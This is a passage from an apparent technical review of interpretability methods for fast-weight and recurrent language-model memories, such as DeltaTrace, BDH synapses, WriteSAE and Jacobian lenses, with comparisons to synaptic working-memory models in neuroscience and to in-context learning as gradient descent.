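On these same tasks, DeltaTrace was better than FlashTrace at finding the sentences that contained the requested keys and values, even though it did worse in the deletion test. With eight keys in the hybrid model, its top tenth of tokens included 14.6% of this evidence, compared with 10.7% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace may have done worse in the deletion test because it divides up the effect of removing all the tokens together, whereas the first steps of the test leave most of the text in place. Even a good division of that total effect doesn't necessarily give a good order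 for removing tokens one after another.

The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace overall. The test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses in its reference prompt, and by the last step the masked prompt is identical to the reference prompt. DeltaTrace therefore explains the same change that the test measures, while FlashTrace uses no reference.

The tests are also weak evidence for the negative scores, which are one of DeltaTrace's main attractions. MAS sets these scores to zero. RISE ranks the tokens with negative scores last, but the evaluation prevents the curve from rising again, so it can't show that removing an opposing token made the response more likely. Checking the negative scores would require masking the opposing tokens on their own.

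DeltaTrace shows that exact bookkeeping through a hybrid model is computationally practical. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 for a single hop of FlashTrace, and used somewhat less memory. Its extra memory grows linearly with text length for both Gated DeltaNet and attention layers.

### A masked token still writes to the memory

When an end-of-sequence token replaces a word, the network still computes a key, a value and gates for the token and uses them to update the memory matrix. If the model has learned that this token marks the end of a document, it might even clear much of the memory when it reads one. Part of the measured difference would then come from the mask and not from the missing word. Liang and colleagues use only this mask, so it isn't clear how much their scores would change with another. Basu and Chakraborty's results for attention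 depended heavily on whether they deleted or replaced tokens, which suggests that the change could be large.

Masking also creates unusual inputs, such as the blacked-out images in the tests of hidden attention, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost information it needed. Such a test uses the same masking for every method, so it is better for ranking the methods than for showing that the top-ranked one is faithful.

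DeltaTrace's scores also depend on which tokens the user masks, because every token that stays the same in both runs scores zero, however much the response depends on it. If the user masks the context but not the question, for example, the question scores zero. DeltaTrace also scores only the original response, so it doesn't show what the model would have written without the masked text.

A more natural reference could avoid some of these problems. DeltaTrace's algebra works for any two prompts whose tokens line up, so the reference doesn't have to consist of masks. In the word-pair task, it could contain "mango=steel" in place of "mango=wood". Both prompts would then be ordinary inputs, and the scores would divide up a more specific difference, namely how much more likely the answer "wood" is with "mango=wood" than with "mango=steel".

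## Can the contents of a fast-weight memory be read as concepts?

Attribution can show that an answer depended on the word "mango", but it doesn't show what the memory contained after the model read it. Looking at the memory matrix doesn't help much, because a single Gated DeltaNet head in a small Qwen3.5 model holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 unlabelled numbers. One response is to design a network in which each number has its own meaning. Another is to train a second network to split an existing network's memory into meaningful parts.

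### A synapse for every pair of neurons

The Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language model from the company Pathway. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) report that the model performs about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer of the same size, and they call the interpretability of its memory "an inherent feature of the BDH architecture". They describe its units as neurons and its fast weights as synapses.

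In each layer, every neuron has two activations, x and y. Neither can be negative, and most of the y activations are zero. The synapses σ follow the additive rule, with y as the value and x as both key and query:

$$\sigma_t=(\sigma_{t-1}+y_t\,x_t^\top)\,U$$

The matrix U makes old entries fade or rotates them according to their age. If only neuron 2 is active in y, with strength 2, and only neuron 3 is active in x, with strength 3, the token adds 6 to the synapse from neuron 3 to neuron 2 and nothing to the others. Kosowski and colleagues interpret a strong synapse as a sign that the text so far favours moving from one neuron's idea to the other's.

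In most fast-weight models, positive and negative contributions to the same cell can cancel, which makes the memory harder to read. In BDH, apart from the effect of the rotation, contributions can only add up, so a high value means the two neurons have been active together. Sparse activity also limits how many synapses each token changes. In one small BDH model, between 2.5% and 7.5% of the neurons in a layer were active in y. If 5% are active in each of x and y, a token changes 0.25% of the synapses.

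But the trained model doesn't store these synapses. With 49,152 neurons, each layer would need about 2.4 billion of them. The model compresses y to 256 numbers before writing, so it stores 12.6 million numbers per layer. Different synapses can look the same after this compression. For example, if the codes of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the stored memory is the same whether neurons 1 and 2 were active together or neuron 3 was active alone. To examine the synapses, Kosowski and colleagues recalculated them from the activations at every token. As with implicit attention, the explanation comes from a record of the run, not from the memory the model reads.

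### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues trained a BDH model to translate proceedings of the European Parliament. They searched for synapses that distinguish sentences about a concept from other sentences, and show two, one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse strengthens at "British Pound" in English and at "livre sterling" in French, so it responds to more than one word.

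To confirm this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that don't mention currencies, then compared the synapse's values for the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test. The test's statistic, U, counts the pairs in which the currency sentence has the higher value. U was 2,368 out of 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, or 94.7%, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴. They also report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect separation. The usual formula gives 2 × 2,368 / 2,500 − 1 = 0.89, but the difference is too small to matter.

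This is good evidence that the synapse tracks something about currencies, because the sentences were new, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole memory is readable. The part of the matrix that Kosowski and colleagues examined, one of four heads in one of eight layers, has at least 150 million entries. Two examples can't show what share of these entries have a recognizable meaning. Searching that many entries might also turn up a few with recognizable meanings in a model that nobody designed to be interpretable.

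The test also doesn't establish that the synapse has only one meaning. All 50 comparison sentences were about politics, so a synapse that responded to money in general would also have passed. Sentences about bank loans or food prices would have been a harder test. The synapse may also add little to what its neurons show. It strengthens only when both neurons are active, and Kosowski and colleagues attribute its selectivity to the neurons' sparse activity. If one neuron responds only to currencies, a user could learn the same thing from that neuron, though the synapse keeps the information for longer.

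They also didn't alter either synapse to see whether the translation changed, so the evidence is correlational, like that from a probe. It seems feasible to subtract one synapse's compressed contribution from the stored memory while the model translates a sentence about the pound, and check whether "livre sterling" becomes less likely.

None of the follow-ups published in August 2026 fills these gaps. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) presents the same test as "proof of interpretability" and suggests that users could monitor synapses while the model makes a decision. For CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), an outside developer trained a model with 25 million weights on Polish text. The developer confirmed that the architecture can be trained but didn't retest the synapses, and notes that these still need careful causal validation. *BDH-CQ* (2026) analyses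 the behaviour of a new, larger relative of the model that solves visual puzzles. According to Pathway, outside auditors reproduced its puzzle score without access to the weights, so they couldn't have examined its synapses.

### Single entries or combinations of entries

Most fast-weight models store items in superposition, so there is little reason to expect a single memory entry to have a meaning. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a circuit that a Mamba model can use to recall pairs of items. The circuit turns each item into a random-looking code before storing it, so every memory entry contains a little of every pair and has no meaning on its own.

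Research on compression suggests that directions, each a weighted combination of all the key positions, are a better unit than single positions for describing a trained memory. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) reduced the memory of a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights to a quarter of its size and tested the model on questions with four possible answers. The full model got 70.5% right. Accuracy fell to 33.2% when the reduced memory kept a selection of the original key positions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but only to 60.4% when it kept directions. Part of this advantage came from keeping more directions in the heads that needed them. Giving every head the same number lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, depending on the amount of compression.

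### Do tools made for transformers carry over?

Some techniques for finding meaningful directions in transformers also work on recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV. They steered outputs by adding a vector to the activations, decoded the model's provisional prediction at each layer, and tried to recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of the techniques worked, and the models' compressed memory made it possible to improve some of them.

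*Towards Universality* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but its autoencoders have 12,288 components for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, so some of the differences it finds may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. It decomposes the residual stream, which is each token's representation as it passes from layer to layer. This shows what a layer has just read from its memory and passed on, but not what else the memory contains.

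*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) instead divides a Mamba model's parameters into modules, including one that controls how the memory changes, and examines which are most useful for steering. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that earlier work on transformers still hadn't addressed questions such as how recurrent states store information and whether they hold it in superposition.

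### Components shaped like a single write

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the memory matrix. Each component is an outer product of two 128-number vectors, the same form as the write a single token makes in Gated DeltaNet, so one component can take the place of one write. An ordinary autoencoder would treat the matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers and learn components of that length.

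Young recorded the memories of the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B while it read 5,000 web passages. For each head, the autoencoder learned 2,048 components and had to reproduce each memory from about 32 of them. In the head Young studied most closely, only 316 components were ever active on new text. One was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at parts of names that had just appeared.

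In the main test, Young takes a token where a component is active and replaces the model's own write with that component, at the strength the autoencoder assigned to it. The model then continues as usual, and Young measures how far its final predictions differ from those of an unaltered run. One control run only deletes the write, and another replaces it with a random component of the same strength. The table shows the median divergence for one head in each of three layers, where 0 would mean identical predictions.

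| Layer | Learned component | Write deleted | Random component | Learned component beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned component came closer to the original predictions than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. It usually came closer than the random component too, so inserting an arbitrary component doesn't produce the same result.

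### How much does beating deletion show?

Beating deletion is an easy test, because a component can pass by restoring only a small part of the write's effect. The divergences measure how much is still missing. They are averages of logarithms, so a divergence of 1.09 means the tokens the altered model favours are typically about three times as likely as in the original run. In layer 9, the component reduces this factor from 3 to 1.5. In layer 1, the factor falls from about 17 to 8, so the predictions are still very different from the original ones.

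Another experiment leaves it unclear how much these writes matter. Young took the 222 components that most resembled real writes and, across 20 passages, deleted every write in the main head where any of them was active. This made the model's predictions worse by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size made them worse by 0.226. The small effect of these deletions is hard to reconcile with the large divergences that followed the deletion of a single write.

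Resembling the real write also made little difference to how well a component did on the main replacement test, so a component can pass without being a good copy of what the model wrote. Some components partly shared the direction of the model's own writes, with a typical cosine of 0.26 (1 would mean the same direction), while others were nearly at right angles to them. The first group beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the second 89.0%, a difference well within chance. Young suggests that the test can't detect the mismatch because components in the second group are normally weak. Enlarging one of them to the size of a real write made the divergence about 13 times that of deletion.

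The special shape wasn't essential in this model either. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder, then converted its components to outer products. In the main head, the converted components beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. The shape did help in a Mamba-2 model, where WriteSAE beat deletion at 82.9% of positions and the converted components did so at 76.3%. In RWKV-7, both methods did slightly worse than deletion.

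The method also didn't work when Young repeated the test in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The components beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memories more accurately than in the smaller model. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole memory, which doesn't guarantee that its components match individual writes. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the components are the units the model uses.

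The most serious problem for reading the memory may be that the autoencoder's components depend on the random numbers used to start its training. When Young retrained it with different random numbers, fewer than 1% of the components had a close match in the other run, although the number of each kind was similar. The breast cancer rules also varied between networks, but each of those networks had learned its own categories. Here, two researchers could describe the memory of the same language model with almost entirely different lists of components.

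### Predicting what a component will do

If a component is a real part of the memory, it should be possible to calculate its effect on the output. Young gives a formula for how adding a component changes the logit of a token, the score that the softmax turns into a probability:

$$\Delta\ell\approx G\,(w\cdot q_t)\,(v\cdot u)$$

Here $w$ is the component's key side and $v$ its value side, $q_t$ is the query that reads the memory, and $u$ is the vector that the model associates with the output token. $G$ is the share of the component that survives until it is read. If the memory keeps 90% of the component at each of ten steps, $G$ is about 0.35. If the two products are 2 and 3, the logit then rises by about 2.1.

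The formula leaves out the delta rule's corrections, which are small if later keys have little in common with $w$. It also ignores the layers between the memory and the output. Young reports that the formula accounts for almost all the variation in the measured changes, with a median R² of 0.98.

That figure overstates how well the formula predicts. The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G also includes the effect of the later layers, and Young fitted G to the measurements separately for each combination of prompt, component and output token. The high R² shows that the effects have roughly the expected form once their size is known. R² was high only for the most likely tokens and fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th. In Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula did worse than predicting the average change.

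A stricter test used the formula to choose in advance a memory write that should make a given token more likely. The token's logit moved in the right direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and actual size of the change was only 0.16.

Stronger edits can change what the model writes. Young inserted the chosen direction at three positions in a row, at three times the strength of a normal write. Tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with 100 without the edit. The combined results imply that the three other kinds of token Young tried never appeared, with or without the edit. These directions came from the formula, not the autoencoder, so the experiment shows that the memory can influence the text but doesn't test whether the learned components are concepts.

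Young erased one component's contribution at the 150 positions where it was active, and the token it promotes became about 11% less likely. The same kind of write had no clear effect where the component was normally inactive. In Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening the components that were most active at the ends of sentences reduced the number of line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening a random component slightly increased it. But in another head of the same model, strengthening the components most active on names didn't change how often the model wrote capitalized words, so the label "active on names" would not have predicted their effect.

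### Checking whether a memory has kept a particular fact

A probe is simpler than an autoencoder when researchers already know what they are looking for. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used probes to find out why Mamba-2 models often fail to retrieve a number from a phonebook, even when the prompt gives the name before the list. In that case the model has to remember only one entry, so its memory should be large enough.

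They compared ordinary phonebooks with ones that had the word "target" in front of the right entry. The marker more than doubled the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights on long lists. To see what the memory contained, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a probe for each layer to predict the right profession from the memory matrix. With the marker, the probes did better and succeeded in earlier layers. This suggests that without the marker the models often fail to store the entry properly, rather than storing it and failing to read it back. Boesch and Wee had inferred something similar, but only from their models' wrong answers.

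A probe can't show why the entry was missing, so Yarden and colleagues also intervened on the gates that set how strongly the model writes each token. They copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the marker into a run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of runs with the marker, and the reverse exchange lowered it to the level of runs without it. Further probes suggested that the gates responded too late. Without the marker, a token's representation took nearly ten layers to show fully that the entry was relevant, and the gates lagged several layers behind, so the number had already passed through some of the layers that should have stored it.

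### Reading words from the memory

A probe for 20 professions can't detect any other concept. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) use a method called a Jacobian lens, which translates the memory into words from the model's whole vocabulary and needs no examples of the concepts. They measure how small changes in the memory affect the model's final representation and average this effect over 1,000 ordinary texts. They then use the average to convert any memory into a ranking of words.

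Wang and Reid tested the lens with prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, the answer to "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" is "Canada", and the intermediate concept is Seattle or Washington. They scored how high the intermediate concept ranked in the layer where it ranked highest. The table shows the scores for a Mamba-2 model on five of the six kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

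| Task | Residual stream | Memory | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The memory was more readable than the residual stream in every row, though the scores for associations and poetry were low. It also kept some concepts readable for longer. In one layer, "Seattle" ranked first in the memory from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border". Some concepts were not readable in the memory, however. When asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, the model correctly answered 5, but "May" never reached the top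 100 in the memory.

Wang and Reid then edited the memory and the residual stream to replace one concept with another. With one method, the new concept was among the Mamba-2 model's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. Getting the models to use the new concept to answer a question was much harder. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, a question about the scientist's first name should lead to "Isaac", but this method often made the models output the new concept itself, "Newton". An older method, which exchanges the two concepts, produced the requested answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials in each of three Mamba models.

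The lens finds directions that make a word more likely in the output, so strengthening them would be expected to make the model output that word. A high rank for "Newton" is therefore better evidence that the model is likely to output "Newton" than that it is reasoning about him. The low success rates may partly reflect weak models, since the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. In Mamba-3, editing only the memory produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but making the same kind of edit to both the memory and the residual stream never did.

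## Can a memory be held where activations do not show it?

Wang and Reid could find "Seattle" in their Mamba-2 model's memory while it processed the words "its northern border", but not in the activations passing between its layers. A list of active features would have left it out. Grossberg's explanations of adaptive resonance networks are lists of this kind, and they are complete only if whatever the network remembers is also active. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this is true of the brain. The traditional theory is that neurons keep an item in working memory by continuing to fire after the stimulus has gone. Stokes (2015) argued in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* that the pattern of connections between neurons can hold the item even when their firing doesn't show it.

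### How recent use changes a synapse

A synapse passes a signal by releasing a chemical transmitter. Each time the sending neuron fires, it uses up some transmitter, which weakens the next signal. Firing also lets calcium build up in the nerve ending, so the next firing releases a larger share of the remaining transmitter. Neuroscientists call the weakening depression and the strengthening facilitation, and both together short-term synaptic plasticity. The changes fade within seconds.

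Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks based a model of working memory on this in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). Each neuron has two extra variables. One, $x$, is the fraction of its transmitter that is available, and the other, $u$, is the fraction of this that the next spike will release:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1-x}{\tau_x}-u\,x\,r,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\frac{U-u}{\tau_u}+U(1-u)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the neuron's firing rate and $U$ is the resting value of $u$. The transmitter variable $x$ recovers with time constant $\tau_x = 0.2$ seconds and $u$ with $\tau_u = 1.5$ seconds, so facilitation outlasts depression. The strength of a synapse is its ordinary weight multiplied by $ux$.

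Suppose $U$ is 0.2, a burst of firing leaves $u$ at 0.7 and $x$ at 0.2, and the neuron then stays silent.

| Time | $u$ | $x$ | Factor $ux$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Just after the burst | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 seconds later | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 1 second later | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 3 seconds later | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

At first the synapse is weaker than before, because it has little transmitter left. Half a second later it is 2.6 times as strong as at rest, although the neuron hasn't fired again.

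In the model, neurons that respond to the same item excite one another, so stronger synapses between them make the group easier to activate. A brief input to the entire network then makes only that group fire, even though the input carries no information about the item. This burst raises $u$ again and renews the memory. With stronger background input, the group produces such bursts by itself, and with still stronger input it fires continuously, so the same model can produce both silent storage and persistent firing.

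In these synapses, both variables belong to the sending neuron, so all its outgoing connections change by the same factor, which is not true of the fast weights in language models. A network of 100 neurons may have nearly 10,000 connections, but it has only 100 of these factors. These factors can record which neurons were recently active but not a new link between two of them, so they couldn't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, make this objection and propose a fast change that depends on the neurons at both ends, which is closer to the outer products that fast-weight networks write.

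### Decoding an item from activity and from synapses

In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks whose synapses followed these equations. Each network had 100 recurrent neurons, half with mainly facilitating synapses and half with mainly depressing ones. In the simplest task, the network received a pattern moving in one of eight directions for half a second. After a one-second delay, it received another pattern and had to indicate whether both patterns moved in the same direction.

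Every 10 milliseconds, the researchers used one set of classifiers to predict the remembered direction from the neurons' activity and another to predict it from the synaptic factors. Throughout the delay, the classifiers using synaptic factors were right every time in all 20 networks. By the end of the delay, those using activity were right less than 40% of the time in every network, and no better than chance (12.5%) in 15 of them.

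To find out whether the networks held the memory in their activities or in their synaptic factors, the researchers swapped one or the other between trials just before the second pattern. In 14 of those 15 networks, swapping the activities made no significant difference, while swapping the synaptic factors reduced performance to chance. Setting all activity to zero for the last 100 milliseconds of the delay had only a marginal effect. A list of active features would not have shown the memory at all in these networks.

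Silent storage worked only for short delays. Some networks could still store a memory silently for 2 seconds, but none could for 2.5 seconds. When the researchers shortened the time constants to 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, no network could store a memory silently.

It also depended on what the network had to do with the direction, as the next table shows.

| Task | Networks whose activity no longer showed the direction |
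|---|---|
| Compare two patterns | 15 of 20 |
| Compare one pattern with three later ones | 18 of 20, by the last delay |
| The same, but a wrong pattern may appear twice in a row | at most 1 of 20 |
| Decide whether the second direction is the first turned by 90° | 0 of 20 |
| Learn only during the delay whether to apply the 90° turn | 0 of 20 |

The equations suggest that this is because a silent neuron's $r$ is zero, so its $u$ and $x$ drift back to their resting values whatever the other neurons are doing. The network therefore can't combine the remembered direction with a new instruction until some neurons fire.

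A network can avoid some of this work by transforming the item before storing it. In the task with a fixed turn of 90°, the networks did much of the turning through their slow input weights while the first pattern was still present. In the task where the instruction came later, they couldn't do this, and all 20 networks kept the direction partly in their activity, even on trials that didn't require the turn.

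In the task with repeated patterns, the network instead had to keep the original direction distinct from that of a wrong pattern it had just received, so it stored the two in different formats. When the researchers suppressed one group of inhibitory neurons for 200 milliseconds before the first comparison, the formats became more alike and the network made more mistakes.

The more a task required a network to transform the item, the more clearly the item showed in the network's activity (rank correlation 0.79). This rules out silent manipulation in these networks, but not computation with fast synapses in general. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* describes networks that have no recurrent connections and remember only through fast synaptic changes. They performed about as well as recurrent networks on a range of neuroscience tasks. The computation can happen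 as a new input passes through the changed synapses, so the network needs some activity, but not continuously.

Masse and colleagues also discouraged persistent firing in their networks by penalizing high activity during training and leaving out connections from a neuron to itself, which would have made such firing easier. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* that recurrent networks could hold an item despite distractions with or without short-term synaptic plasticity, so silent storage is not the only workable solution.

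### Does the brain do this?

Nobody can yet measure the strengths of thousands of synapses in a monkey while it remembers something, so the evidence from brains is less direct. In *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied facilitation at synapses between excitatory neurons in the rat's prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory. Their work supports one part of the model, but not the claim that animals use it to remember.

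Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded from an average of 329 units (single neurons or small clusters) at once in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember one of eight locations for about 1.5 seconds. Averaged over trials, the firing showed the location throughout the delay. On single trials, this signal came and went, with "On" periods of about 190 milliseconds and "Off" periods of about 150. The location explained 8.2% of the variation in firing rates during On periods but only 0.7% during Off periods, when firing also fell to its background level.

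The researchers then looked for pairs of neurons that tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of each other. The pairs that did so varied with the remembered location, even during Off periods. Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a location were linked in this way 2.5 times as often as expected. Both findings fit the synaptic model. But the researchers calculated the links from spikes collected over many trials, so the links can't show that the synapses held the location during a particular silence.

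In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from monkeys in a similar task and found persistent firing on single trials. In one trial, the combined firing of 253 units was above its earlier level in 57 of the 60 intervals of the delay. Groups of neurons with the same preferred location also showed no more long silences than chance would produce. Individual neurons paused, but others fired during those pauses.

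The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because Mozumder and colleagues also found Off periods in which firing carried little information about the location. Total firing can stay high while the neurons that distinguish one location from another become less selective. Mozumder and colleagues also recorded from the parietal cortex at the same time. During prefrontal Off periods, selectivity fell by 78% in the prefrontal neurons but by only 30% in the parietal neurons, so an item that disappears from the recorded neurons may still be active elsewhere in the brain. This couldn't happen in Masse's networks, because the researchers could read all 100 neurons.

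Other evidence for silent storage has the same weakness. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (2026) reports that, in monkeys, prefrontal activity lost the trace of an earlier stimulus and later regained it, but notes that other areas may have encoded it in between. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) discusses a 2016 experiment by Rose and colleagues in which a magnetic pulse to the brain brought back the activity pattern of an item that people were passively holding in memory. The pulse may have worked like the uninformative input in Mongillo's model, but the item could also have been in long-term memory.

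Disabling facilitation would be a more direct test. *Mice with impaired synaptic facilitation exhibit deficits in cognitive flexibility* (Le Moing, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) studied mice that lacked a protein needed for facilitation at many synapses. The mice learned fixed rewards normally but had trouble when the rewards changed. This suggests that facilitation matters for flexible behaviour, though the task didn't test whether the mice could hold an item in memory for a few seconds.

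Defenders of persistent firing accept that some memory traces may be silent. Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory*, reject models that rely only on synapses, because firing during the delay determines how well an animal performs. Xiao-Jing Wang (2021), who also worked on Masse's study, considers silent storage suitable for passive traces but not for working memory, which includes manipulating the item. Wang also disputes that silent storage saves energy, since the total number of spikes in a population doesn't rise during the delay. In Berger, Billig and colleagues' *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans* (2025), most of the neurons whose firing changed while people remembered a tone fired less than before. A reduced rate can still carry information, so a search for only the most active neurons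 could miss a memory that is present in the activity.

The recordings are good evidence that an animal can still remember an item when the activity of a local group of neurons no longer shows it. They don't yet show that synapses alone hold the item at those times.

### The third store in Grossberg's theory

Grossberg's own theory contains a store that activations don't show. This medium-term memory, which stands between the STM and LTM traces, is made of transmitter gates. A gate $y$ multiplies the signal on a pathway and habituates, or weakens, with use:

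$$\frac{dy}{dt}=H(K-y)-L\,f(x)\,y$$

Here $f(x)$ is the signal from a unit with activity $x$, $K$ is the gate's resting level, $H$ sets how fast the gate recovers, and $L$ sets how fast the signal depletes it. The equation has the same form as the one for available transmitter in Mongillo's model, with $u$ held constant. The gates can only weaken a pathway, so they record recent use as depression without facilitation.

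Suppose an input sends a signal of 10 to category 1 and 8 to category 2. If both gates are 1, category 1 wins. If recent use has lowered the gate of category 1 to 0.5, the signals that arrive are 5 and 8, and category 2 wins. In ART 3, a version of the theory, Carpenter and Grossberg use this depletion to move the search past a category that has just failed to match.

Someone who knew only the input and the learned weights would expect category 1. The active features would show that category 2 had won and what it matched, but not why category 1 had lost. Explaining the output of a network with these gates therefore requires the state of the gates as well as the two kinds of memory that Grossberg emphasizes. The fuzzy ARTMAP networks in the hospital and breast cancer examples don't have this problem, because the algorithm leaves out the gates.

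### Fast weights between reads

In a fast-weight network, a stored item can be missing from the current activations until a query retrieves it. Suppose the memory holds only the value (2, 0) under the key (1, 0). A query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0), as it would from an empty memory. If the next hundred tokens all produce that query, the layer's outputs are the same as if it had never stored the item, but a later query of (1, 0) still returns (2, 0).

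The item can also change while it is hidden. If a gate halves the matrix at one of those tokens, the layer still outputs (0, 0) at that token, but the later query returns (1, 0) instead. Unlike the synapses in Masse's networks, the matrix doesn't have to fade with time, so an item can stay hidden for thousands of tokens if the gates are near 1.

Someone who tries to explain an output from the current activations alone will therefore miss both the item and what happened to it, so they have to inspect the matrix too. This is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain, because a researcher can copy the matrix at any token and try different queries on the copy without disturbing the run. A query that returns nothing shows only that nothing is stored along that direction. If keys have 128 numbers, a researcher would need 128 independent queries to show that the matrix is empty, which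 is equivalent to reading the whole matrix.

Finding an item in the matrix doesn't show that the network will use it. In the task with three later patterns, the synapses of Masse's networks also held the direction of the first of these almost perfectly until the next one arrived, although the network no longer needed it. To find out whether a stored item affects the answer, researchers have to intervene on the memory, as Zeng and colleagues did in the word-pair task.

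## How much of the explanation stays in the slow weights?

The slow weights determine what a network stores, what it retrieves and what it does with the result. Two networks with different slow weights can therefore produce different outputs from the same input, even if attribution shows that both relied on the same parts of it. This is easiest to see in a small network with hand-chosen slow weights.

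### The same examples, three predictions

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their slow weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. To study how this might work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used linear regression. Each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. An ordinary program could start with a guess $W_0$ for the relation between them and improve it with one step of gradient descent:

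$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and η is the learning rate. The sum has the same form as an additive fast-weight memory, with the input as the key and the error $W_0x_i-y_i$ as the value. A linear-attention layer can therefore carry out the step if its slow weights compute these keys and values. For tokens that each contain one pair $(x_i, y_i)$, these matrices do so:

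$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

$W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and drop the output, $W_V$ computes the error, and $P$ scales what the layer reads from memory. With its sign flipped, the result is the prediction of a model after one step of gradient descent. The starting guess and the learning rate are part of the slow weights and do not appear in the prompt.

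Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3.

| Slow weights | Attention to the two examples | Stored errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_0$ = 0, η = 0.2 | 3 and 6 | −2 and −4 | 3 |
| $W_0$ = 0, η = 0.4 | 3 and 6 | −2 and −4 | 6 |
| $W_0$ = 1, η = 0.2 | 3 and 6 | −1 and −2 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the layer adds 3 × (−2) and 6 × (−4) to get −30, then multiplies by η/N = 0.1 and reverses the sign to get 3. In the last row, the memory contributes only 1.5, and the starting guess supplies the other 3.

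A heat map of the attention would look the same in all three cases. Multiplying the attention by the stored errors doesn't distinguish them either, because the second example always gets four fifths of the credit for the memory's contribution. Only the slow weights explain why one network answers 3 and another answers 6.

### Do trained models learn this way?

Weights constructed by hand show what an architecture can do, but training may not produce them, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear-attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, even for inputs from a wider range than in training. The trained weights also matched the construction apart from a difference in scale, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. The construction therefore explains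 this network's slow weights almost completely.

Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. In a network with five different layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights made the predictions worse. A layer with a single softmax head couldn't match gradient descent, but one with two heads came much closer.

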